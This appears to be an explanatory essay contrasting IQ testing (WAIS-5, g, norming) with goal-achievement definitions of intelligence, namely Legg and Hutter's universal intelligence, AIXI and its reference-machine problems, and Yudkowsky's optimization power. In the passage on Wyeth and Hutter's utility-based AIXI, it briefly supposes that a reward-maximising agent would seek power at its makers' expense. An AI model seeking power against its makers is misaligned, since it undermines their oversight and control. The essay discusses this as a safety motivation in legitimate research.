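# Goal-achievement definitions of intelligence and how they differ from IQ

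## What IQ tests measure and why AI writers looked for another definition

In psychology, "intelligence" usually means whatever makes some people better than others at mental tests. Psychologists measure it with an IQ battery, a standardised set of short tests, and compare a person's combined score with other people's. Writers on artificial intelligence, especially those who write about its risks, usually use the word to mean how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. This is a goal-achievement definition.

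Four such definitions come up often. Universal intelligence, devised by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's average success over a vast range of environments. Optimization power is how unlikely such a good outcome would have been without the agent. Efficient cross-domain optimization, defined by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is optimization power across many kinds of problem, relative to the resources used. Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

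The two meanings are similar enough that people confuse them without noticing. People who plan well often do well on IQ tests too, but neither definition guarantees this. How far the pattern might fail for something that is not a person depends on what an IQ test involves.

### Inside an IQ battery

Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905, as Legg and Hutter recount in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and Binet compared each child's result with those of children the same age. The best-known descendant for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5). *Measure more with WAIS-5* (2025), an outline from the test's publisher, Pearson, lists twenty subtests in five domains: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing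 speed. Seven of the subtests make up the full-scale IQ and take about 45 minutes.

They are quite homely tasks. For Vocabulary the person defines words, and for Similarities she explains how two objects or ideas are alike. Block Design is a matter of assembling red and white blocks to match a picture, against the clock. In Matrix Reasoning she picks the image that completes a pattern, and in Figure Weights the weights that would balance a drawn scale. For Digit Sequencing she hears a string of digits and repeats them in ascending order. For Coding she copies symbols according to a key, as fast as she can. (*Testing a Cognitive Control Model of Human Intelligence* has short descriptions of most of these tasks as they stood in the previous edition.)

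The examiner settles nearly everything else in advance. The examiner sets the goal (copy this pattern), supplies the materials (these blocks), keeps the time and knows what counts as a right answer. The person may not ask anyone for help, look anything up, or decide that another pattern is more worth building. Working quickly can add points. Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) lists a Block Design score of 31 for an invented examinee, including three bonus points for speed. Apart from time, the person has no resources to manage, and nothing they do on one item changes what they will face an hour or a year later.

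John Raven designed his Progressive Matrices to depend less on language and culture, so every problem is a pattern of simple shapes with a piece missing. For example, the first row of a grid might show one dot, then two, then three, and each row below might repeat the sequence with a new shape. The last cell is blank, and the person chooses what belongs there from a handful of options. The standard form has sixty problems, and examiners often set no time limit. Legg and Hutter point out that many answers would fit some rule, and that the right answer is the one that fits the simplest rule. Doing well therefore takes a preference for simple explanations as well as skill at spotting patterns. Legg and Hutter build the same preference into their own measure of intelligence.

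### How raw points become an IQ

A raw score, such as 31 points on Block Design, can only be interpreted by comparing it with other people's scores. The original IQ divided the age at which a child's performance was typical by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This never worked for adults, because a forty-year-old isn't expected to perform twice as well as a twenty-year-old. Modern tests instead compare people with a reference sample. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the WAIS-5 sample consists of 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, whom the publisher tested between February 2023 and January 2024 and chose to match the census on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region.

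The examiner first converts each raw score into a scaled score, on a scale where people of the same age average 10 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3. The examiner then uses a second table to convert the sum of the scaled scores into an IQ, on a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. In Pearson's example, a 70-year-old woman has seven scaled scores of 14, 15, 11, 12, 10, 9 and 11, which add up to 82, compared with 70 for an average person. Her IQ is 111, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 106 to 116. She scores about three-quarters of a standard deviation above the mean, ahead of 77 per cent of people her age.

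Pearson's example also has a column comparing her scores with those of people aged 20 to 34. Her Block Design score drops from 11 among her peers to 8 in this group, even though she built the same patterns in the same time.

The comparison group's performance also changes over time. Americans improved at IQ tests by about three points a decade for most of the last century, a rise known as the Flynn effect, so a person scored against old norms gets too high a score. Winter and colleagues looked at 186 people who took both the 2008 and the 2024 editions and found that the rise had slowed to about 1.2 points a decade. American law forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, so courts have had to decide whether to subtract the extra points from a defendant's score.

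The test still ranks people against one another very consistently. The full-scale IQ has a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and when 201 people took the test twice, about a month apart, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.93.

### What the subtests have in common

IQ tests combine scores on tasks as different as vocabulary and block-building because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The table illustrates this with invented but fairly typical correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that a score on one doesn't help predict the score on the other.

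| | Vocabulary | Similarities | Matrix Reasoning | Block Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Similarities | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Matrix Reasoning | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Block Design | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so a statistician can look for the single weighted sum of the four tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Here that sum captures about 64 per cent of the differences and correlates at roughly 0.8 with each test. This is the simplest version of the calculation behind g, the general factor. In real test batteries, which are more varied, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences on a given test.

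The scoring example allows a rough check on this. If scores on the seven WAIS-5 subtests were unrelated, a sum of 82 would be unusual and would convert to an IQ of about 123. It converts to only 111 because people who score high on one subtest tend to score high on the others, which makes such sums fairly common. The two IQs imply that the average correlation among the seven subtests is about one half.

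Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern, thought a real general ability caused it. The correlations alone do not prove that, and they are less uniform than textbook tables suggest. *g versus c*, which compares the intelligence of individuals with that of groups, notes that the matrices from hundreds of IQ tests often contain low, zero or negative correlations, though it treats these as a reason to drop bad items, not as a refutation of g.

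The g factor summarises differences between people. If everyone could suddenly solve twice as many problems of every kind, the correlations between test scores could stay the same. A single machine has no such correlations to summarise. Someone could score it by comparing it with people, but g would still be a pattern in the human data.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided the general factor into fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity for dealing with unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. The table hints at this split, since the two verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the visual tests. Comparisons across ages show it more clearly. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 adults from the WAIS-5 sample, adjusting for each age group's schooling. Verbal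 scores were highest at ages 45 to 54, while fluid reasoning and processing speed were highest at 20 to 24. The study compared different people at each age rather than following the same people over time, so some of the gap may reflect differences between generations, but peaks so far apart are hard to explain with a single ability.

Most psychologists now accept a hierarchical model of intelligence, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and verbal comprehension below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The WAIS-5 has much the same structure, with a full-scale IQ at the top, five domain scores below it, and twenty subtests at the bottom.

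### What psychologists say intelligence is

Psychologists' own definitions of intelligence often refer to getting things done, which this section has not yet mentioned. David Wechsler, who devised the Wechsler scale, defined intelligence as a global ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Binet called the essential faculty judgement, and also practical sense, initiative and the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. Robert Sternberg went further and defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball.

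The subtests clearly don't match these definitions. Wechsler wrote about acting purposefully, but his tests had people define words and copy symbols at a desk, for purposes the examiner had chosen.

Legg and Hutter collected ten definitions of this type and looked for what they share. In all of them, a person interacts with something outside herself. They refer to success or "profit", which implies a goal, though none specifies which one. They also emphasize learning, which implies that she does not fully know her surroundings beforehand. Legg and Hutter summarized these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." On this account, the goal-achievement definition expresses what psychologists already meant by intelligence.

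Psychology has a tradition of defining intelligence as achieving goals, but it has other traditions too. Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions because they took a similar perspective, and they discuss others that fit less well. Lewis Terman, who revised Binet's test for American children as the Stanford-Binet, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which is rather close to what his test items involve. Legg and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Edwin Boring said in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. In the 1990s, 52 experts signed a statement that includes planning and problem-solving as mental capabilities but doesn't mention whether the person gets what she wants.

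Psychologists also have a good reply to the charge of mismatch. A test need not resemble what it measures. The liquid in a thermometer doesn't resemble a fever, but it can measure one because it rises and falls with body temperature. IQ scores similarly rise and fall, though imperfectly, with success at school and in other mentally demanding pursuits. The reply works as long as performance on the test is linked to performance elsewhere, and researchers established that link by testing humans.

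### Why AI writers set IQ aside

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even if someone could show that a future AI will have "an IQ of 6,455," nobody would have any idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it could be a bundle of special-purpose routines that solve test questions superbly and do little else.

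Part of the problem is the scale. An IQ score is a position in a human population, which has too few people to define very high scores. About one person in 31,600 scores above 160, where the chart in Pearson's score report stops, and the reference sample for the WAIS-5 has only 2,020 people. A score of 6,455 would be about 424 standard deviations above the mean. Taken literally, it would belong to one person in a number with about 39,000 digits, and no population is that large. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. They add that norming the test on machines would not help for long, because machines can differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the spread.

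But an absolute scale would not be enough. If testers ignored the norms and simply counted correct answers, a cheap computer could get the maximum score on Digit Sequencing by sorting each string of digits into ascending order without error. A person's outstanding score there is mild evidence of ability at many other things, because of the correlations in the table, but the computer's score is evidence only that it can sort digits. This seems to be the deeper of the two objections, since no change to the scoring would answer it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, similarly concludes that an AI system's excellent performance on IQ tests does not warrant assuming broad capacities beyond that kind of task. By the same reasoning, a system's errors do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

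Yudkowsky made both complaints with one comparison in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He imagined the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test, which was standardised on the average pigeon and included measures of wingspan and manoeuvrability. Such a test might be excellent for ranking pigeons, but an engineer who trusted it would be comparing his machine with the wrong population. Worse, he would be working on the features that separate good pigeons from bad ones instead of trying to understand lift. Yudkowsky also asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, to show that all the evidence on IQ's market value comes from variation within one species.

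He also required a definition of intelligence to give credit for creative shortcuts, which no IQ test could do. In chess, it is illegal to simply remove the opponent's queen from the board, but most of life has no such rules, and finding a move nobody had thought of is a large part of what people admire as cleverness. An IQ test disqualifies anyone who takes the equivalent shortcut of reading the examiner's answer sheet.

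The comparison with pigeons leaves out that Fly-Q would be easy to administer. A psychologist can find out a stranger's IQ in 45 minutes, while Yudkowsky conceded that his own preferred measure cannot be computed for any real-world problem. The writers who gave up on IQ traded a practical test for a concept that could apply to a machine, an animal or a company.

### Agents, environments and preferences

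The replacement concepts use a few basic terms, which a dinner party can illustrate. A man has invited friends to dinner at eight. He is the *agent*, the system that acts. The *environment* is everything he acts on and receives observations from, including the oven, the shops, the traffic and the friends. An *outcome* is a way the evening might turn out. He would most like to have a hot roast on the table at eight. A hot roast at half past nine would be worse, a delivered pizza would be worse still, and everyone going home hungry would be worst of all. His own ranking of these outcomes from worst to best is his *preference ordering*.

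Suppose a man is cooking a roast when his oven breaks. He could take the roast to a neighbour's, cut it up and make a stew on the hob, or give up. On a goal-achievement definition, his intelligence depends on how highly he ranks the outcome he achieves. Being able to explain how ovens work counts only insofar as it helps him fix this one. Going to the neighbour's is a legitimate solution, and may well be his most intelligent choice.

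The ranking is his own. Another man, who dislikes company and invited people only out of duty, might put "everyone leaves by half past eight" at the top, and then the broken oven would help him. Goal-achievement definitions take the ranking as given and measure success against it, however odd or unpleasant it is. They appeal to people who worry about AI largely because they make it possible to call a system highly intelligent without assuming that its goals are sensible.

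A ranking also gives less information than a set of numbers. It places pizza above hunger but doesn't show by how much. That is enough for some purposes, but averaging a good evening with a bad one requires a number for each.

One evening is also poor evidence. Almost anybody would have managed with a working oven and a forgiving recipe, and a power cut can ruin even a competent cook's dinner. To tell skill from luck, an observer has to ask either how the man would do across many different evenings or how the evening would have gone if nobody had been trying. Legg and Hutter took the first approach and extended it about as far as possible.

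## Universal intelligence as average success across environments

Legg and Hutter wanted to turn "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a number. This definition of intelligence comes from their earlier short paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares rival definitions, groups it with a similar one by the AI researcher Pei Wang and calls this approach one of the closest things the field has to a consensus. But the definition doesn't specify what a goal is, which environments count, or how much each one counts.

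### Actions, observations and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter chose a reward because a tester can't explain a task in words to a dog or to some machines. An animal trainer uses treats instead, and the dog works out what earns them. In a narrow sense, the dog's goal is always to get the treat, but the trainer can make the treat depend on almost anything.

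"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" gives the Two Coins Game as an example. In each round someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins the player should always guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. But if the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 becomes the better guess, and a player who keeps count will eventually notice and switch.

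Legg and Hutter write the agent as π, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible action. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives a probability for each observation and reward. Neither rule describes what goes on inside the agent, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

An agent's success in an environment, V, is its expected total reward, or the average total it would collect if it could play the whole game many times from the start. Suppose the Two Coins Game lasts ten rounds and each correct guess earns a tenth of a point. An agent that always guesses 1 has a V of 0.5 with fair coins and 0 with coins that always land heads. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in any environment to at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1 and they don't need to choose a rate for discounting later rewards.

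In this definition, the reward comes from outside the agent, unlike the dinner-party host's own ranking of outcomes. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification, since the universe doesn't supply rewards, and the pain of touching a hot pan is a person's own interpretation of what happened. But an agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they include it in the environment for convenience. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, objects that somebody still has to specify the reward, and looks for a standard choice that would make it less arbitrary.

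### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This covers games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. It probably covers the physical universe too, since no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

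There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Number series in IQ tests reward the same preference, as do Raven's matrices. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. The answer 58 would be marked wrong, even though the rule behind it fits the four given numbers perfectly.

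They measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer, the *reference machine*, print it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes its rule.

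An environment with complexity K gets the weight 2^−K, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for every bit, the chance of producing one particular 10-bit program would be 1 in 1,024. An environment whose shortest description is 10 bits long gets the same weight.

The universal intelligence of an agent, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is its success in every environment, multiplied by the environment's weight and added up:

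Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

A simplified example has three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and two agents. The specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment and poorly in the other two. The generalist performs moderately well in the two simple ones.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's V | Adds | Generalist's V | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
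| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Υ | | | about 0.03 | | about 0.18 |

The generalist scores more than five times as high as the specialist. The specialist's perfect performance in the 10-bit environment adds less than a thousandth of a point, and it could have gained as much by raising its score in the simplest environment from 0.1 to 0.104. The real sum favors simple environments even more heavily. If the shortest description of some game took 1,000 bits, mastering it would add at most about 10^−301. Complex environments can matter together because there are so many of them, but hardly any single task that people care about matters on its own.

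This is a less serious problem than it looks, because a simple environment isn't necessarily easy. A few lines of code can define a puzzle that nobody can solve. A complex environment can also be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with an enormously rich structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. They still weight environments by complexity because they want the score to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which is about the simplicity of explanations, not of winning strategies.

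### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked their formula against some simple agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that are trying to fail. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also gets a very low score, because it is superb in one complex environment and useless in the rest. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it.

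A very basic learner has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise acts at random. This lets it pick up some regularity in a huge number of environments, but it still misses simple patterns. For example, if an environment rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The basic learner can't discover this because it has no record of its previous action. A second learner that remembers the last two steps can, so it ranks higher. A third, which also looks two rewards ahead, ranks higher still.

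These rankings are informal arguments, not calculations, and Legg and Hutter concede that rankings are hard to establish for more sophisticated agents. They don't know where a human would rank. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they suspect that a person's universal intelligence might not be far above that of some machine learning algorithms. The definition leaves this question open even though it was distilled from psychologists' accounts of human intelligence.

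No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one an initial probability of 2^−K. After each observation and reward, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that AIXI's top score isn't surprising, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that defines the score.

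AIXI also starts with no knowledge. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because an agent built with knowledge of Earth would drive better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, argues that AIXI is a learning algorithm and so should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure. Anyone comparing it with a finished model should first give AIXI the same training data. Universal intelligence counts all the mistakes an agent makes while learning about its environment, whereas an IQ battery tests adults after decades of schooling and awards points for vocabulary.

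*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, less dependent on rewards by letting it value whole histories of events with a utility function. Part of the motive is safety, since an agent that maximises a reward signal would arguably seek power at its makers' expense, whatever they chose to reward. However, some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting anything after a certain point, so the utility function has to assign values to histories that break off. The break could be read as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the breaks match real chances of dying.

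### Why luck doesn't count

V is expected reward, not the reward an agent happens to get, and Legg and Hutter defend this choice with an imagined game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, she gets the note. If she says no, the questioner keeps it. He then moves on to the next note. After a few rounds, any sensible player will say yes every time. She doesn't know that the questioner will shoot her if she says yes in round 13. A player too dim to connect the answers with the money might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

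Their formula also ranks the sensible player higher, but only because of its weights. The game with the gun is a computable environment, so it belongs in the sum, and the dim player does better in it. If we count only the money, and the dim player says *no* in round 13 and *yes* in every other round, she gets 19 notes in either game, while the sensible player gets 12 in the game with the gun and 20 in the ordinary game. The dim player therefore gains seven notes in one game and loses one in the other. But a program for the game with the gun has to contain the rules of the ordinary game plus an exception for round 13, and longer programs get less weight. If the exception takes ten bits, each of her seven extra notes counts for 1/1024 as much as the one she loses, and all seven together count for less than a hundredth as much. She would come out ahead only if the exception took two bits or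 fewer. The sum also contains games in which the questioner shoots anyone who says *no* in round 13, and the sensible player does better in those.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. It could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, but it seems to have no intelligence. Any measure based only on behaviour, including universal intelligence, is open to the same objection.

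Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether a machine with a very high Υ uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, because either way it can succeed in a vast range of environments, which is what they set out to measure. They say much the same about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules. Υ already reflects any understanding that improves performance somewhere, and they have no practical use for understanding that never affects performance.

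*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a lookup table like the one in Block's example can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The table stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to a fixed number of steps, after which the agent can do anything. The paper's version of the measure gives later rewards less and less weight, so a long enough table earns nearly all of the score. The table would have to be very large. With only four possible combinations of observation and reward at each step, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps and about 10^60 histories of 100 steps. Building it would also require knowing what AIXI would do in each history.

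Such a table wouldn't look stupid from outside. Each entry depends on everything that has happened so far, so in the Two Coins Game the table would start guessing 2 when the coins turned out to favour heads. That makes Legg and Hutter's reply easier to accept, at least for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, though it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what the machine will do after the last entry. Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that their measure does not count the agent's own computation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead divides by the system's capacity, so a table scores lower than an algorithm with the same outputs.

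### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems show, roughly, that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Suppose an agent has seen a thousand zeros and has to guess the next digit. One possible sequence continues with a zero and another continues with a one. If both count equally, guessing zero is no better than guessing one, so the agent's experience doesn't help it predict the next digit. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence can't exist.

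Legg and Hutter avoid the no-free-lunch theorems by giving more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints a thousand zeros and then switches, so an agent that bets on the pattern continuing will do better on average. They also speculate that someone might prove a limit on the score of any machine people could feasibly build. If humans exceeded that limit, it would prove that something in the human mind is incomputable and of practical use.

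However, the answer also makes the measure depend on the weights, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter can reply that people ordinarily consider it rational to prefer simple explanations, and that doing so has worked well so far. This is a reasonable assumption about the world, but it means that an agent's Υ predicts its success only to the extent that the world is simple in the way the weights assume.

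### A number nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program that prints something would require checking all the shorter ones, but some of them run forever without printing anything, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. Finding a 500-bit program proves that K is at most 500, but a shorter program might still exist.

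Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI, as usually defined, isn't even computable in the limit, which means that no program can keep revising its prediction of AIXI's next action and be guaranteed to settle eventually on the right one. Such a program does exist for near-optimal actions, as they recall in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), but its output wouldn't show when it had settled. Because AIXI is incomputable, it also can't include itself among its hypotheses about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and may meet others like themselves.

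Legg and Hutter defend the measure as a definition rather than a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run a list of statistical tests. But defining randomness as passing those tests would be a mistake, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Defining intelligence as a good score on an IQ battery would have the same problem, because someone could build Bostrom's bundle of special-purpose routines to score well on it.

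This seems right as a defence of the concept, but anyone who wants to calculate a number still has to replace K with something else. Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments and using a version of complexity that also counts running time. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls the measure practically uncomputable and substitutes a finite list of weighted tasks. This is workable, but it's more or less how an IQ battery is designed, and it again raises the question of who chooses the tasks.

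Legg and Hutter themselves now use the measure loosely. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a region far along the scale that ends in AIXI, and say that their use of the score is "not literal". They consider limiting it to tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention giving those of human interest more weight instead.

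### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the computer that runs it. If a machine had a single built-in instruction for "play chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments on that machine. Legg and Hutter chose K partly because the choice of machine has a limited effect on it. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it is first given a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, for any object. For a very complex object, a difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters.

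The translator's length matters for Υ because the weights are powers of two. A 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a 100-bit one by a factor of about 10^30. In the example with three environments, a different machine might need only 1 bit for the specialist's best environment and 3 and 5 bits for the other two. The weights would then be 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. The specialist would score about 0.52 and the generalist about 0.19, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

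Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", unless AIXI expects almost no reward from it. In this example, they construct a machine on which one hypothesis is very simple: the world behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but if it ever does anything else, it enters a state called "hell", where it never gets reward again. An AIXI that uses this machine considers the threat quite likely from the start, so it does nothing. It never learns better, because the world with the threat looks exactly like the normal one to an agent that does nothing.

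This problem arises only for agents that act. A forecaster who starts with a silly hypothesis will see it fail whatever she predicts, and a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of what it does. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros, and the threat makes it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

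AIXI's score can fall arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses an ordinary machine and AIXI uses the bad one. The same can happen if AIXI is unchanged but the measure uses a machine that puts almost all the weight on a world where AIXI's first move leads to hell and every other first move leads to permanent maximum reward. Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

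They also showed that another property thought to distinguish AIXI is shared by every agent. Hutter had proved that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. The same is true of any agent, because there is always an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. A rule could require short translators in both directions between any candidate and some ordinary machine, but a bad machine can pass this test. If AIXI obeys the threat unless its expected reward falls below a thousandth, the translator that lets the bad machine run ordinary programs is only about ten bits long. The translator in the other direction is not much longer than a description of the policy, which is very short for "do nothing". Someone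 also has to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by favouring machines that others can easily simulate, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a condition that any class of natural machines would have to meet, which is a much weaker result than identifying such a class.

Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the virtues of their measure, although they acknowledged in the same paper that the order of two agents can depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter's proofs don't refute this, because they use machines designed to cause problems, but they do show that no theorem supports the expectation. Universal intelligence is objective once the machine is fixed, much as an IQ is objective once the reference sample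 is fixed. The publisher of an IQ test can at least match its sample to the census, whereas nobody has a comparable procedure for choosing a machine.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in this branch of mathematics as relying only on results that hold for every universal machine. Under this rule, universal intelligence could not rank any agent above another, and only ties would remain. If one agent beats another in some environment, the second beats the first in another, so there is always a universal machine that reverses their order.

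Other proposals choose a machine, or at least narrow the choice:

- Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow punishments as well as rewards and consider machines with a certain symmetry between the two. On these machines any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, so nobody could rig the measure in favour of doing nothing.
- *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a Schelling point, a choice people can converge on because they expect others to make it too.
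- *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) studies agents that run inside their environment, and uses the environment itself as the reference machine.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a large language model as the reference machine. Its programs are prompts in ordinary language, and a prompt counts as short if the model assigns its wording a high probability. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a very short program, even though a computer without the model's knowledge could barely compress the list it produces. This makes simplicity correspond to what people find simple. He also replaces K with Levin's Kt, a computable relative that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A working test already uses this approach. It deliberately reintroduces human culture, whereas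 Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation so that it would favour no particular culture or species.

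## Optimization power as the narrowing of outcomes

Yudkowsky took the second approach in his blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which scores a single outcome by how likely anything at least that good would have been if nobody had been trying. The calculation requires the agent's preference ordering and a *base measure*, which gives the probability of each outcome when no optimizer is at work.

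First rank the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences. Then add up the base-measure probabilities of the outcome that occurred and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high. The optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, without the optimizer)

The result is in bits. Each extra bit means that chance alone would have done this well half as often.

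Suppose the dinner-party host's evening can end in eight ways, all equally likely without him. If he gets his favourite, a hot roast at eight o'clock, he scores 3 bits, because an outcome that good would happen by chance one time in eight. His third choice scores about 1.4 bits. The worst outcome scores 0, since every outcome is at least that good.

Now suppose his sister puts a hot roast on the table by eight half the time anyway, and the other seven outcomes share the remaining half equally. His favourite outcome now counts for only 1 bit, even if he does the same work, because it would often have happened without him.

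| Outcome reached | Chance of doing as well (all equally likely) | Bits | Chance of doing as well (best arises half the time) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second best | 1/4 | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 | 9/14 | 0.64 |
| Fourth best | 1/2 | 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
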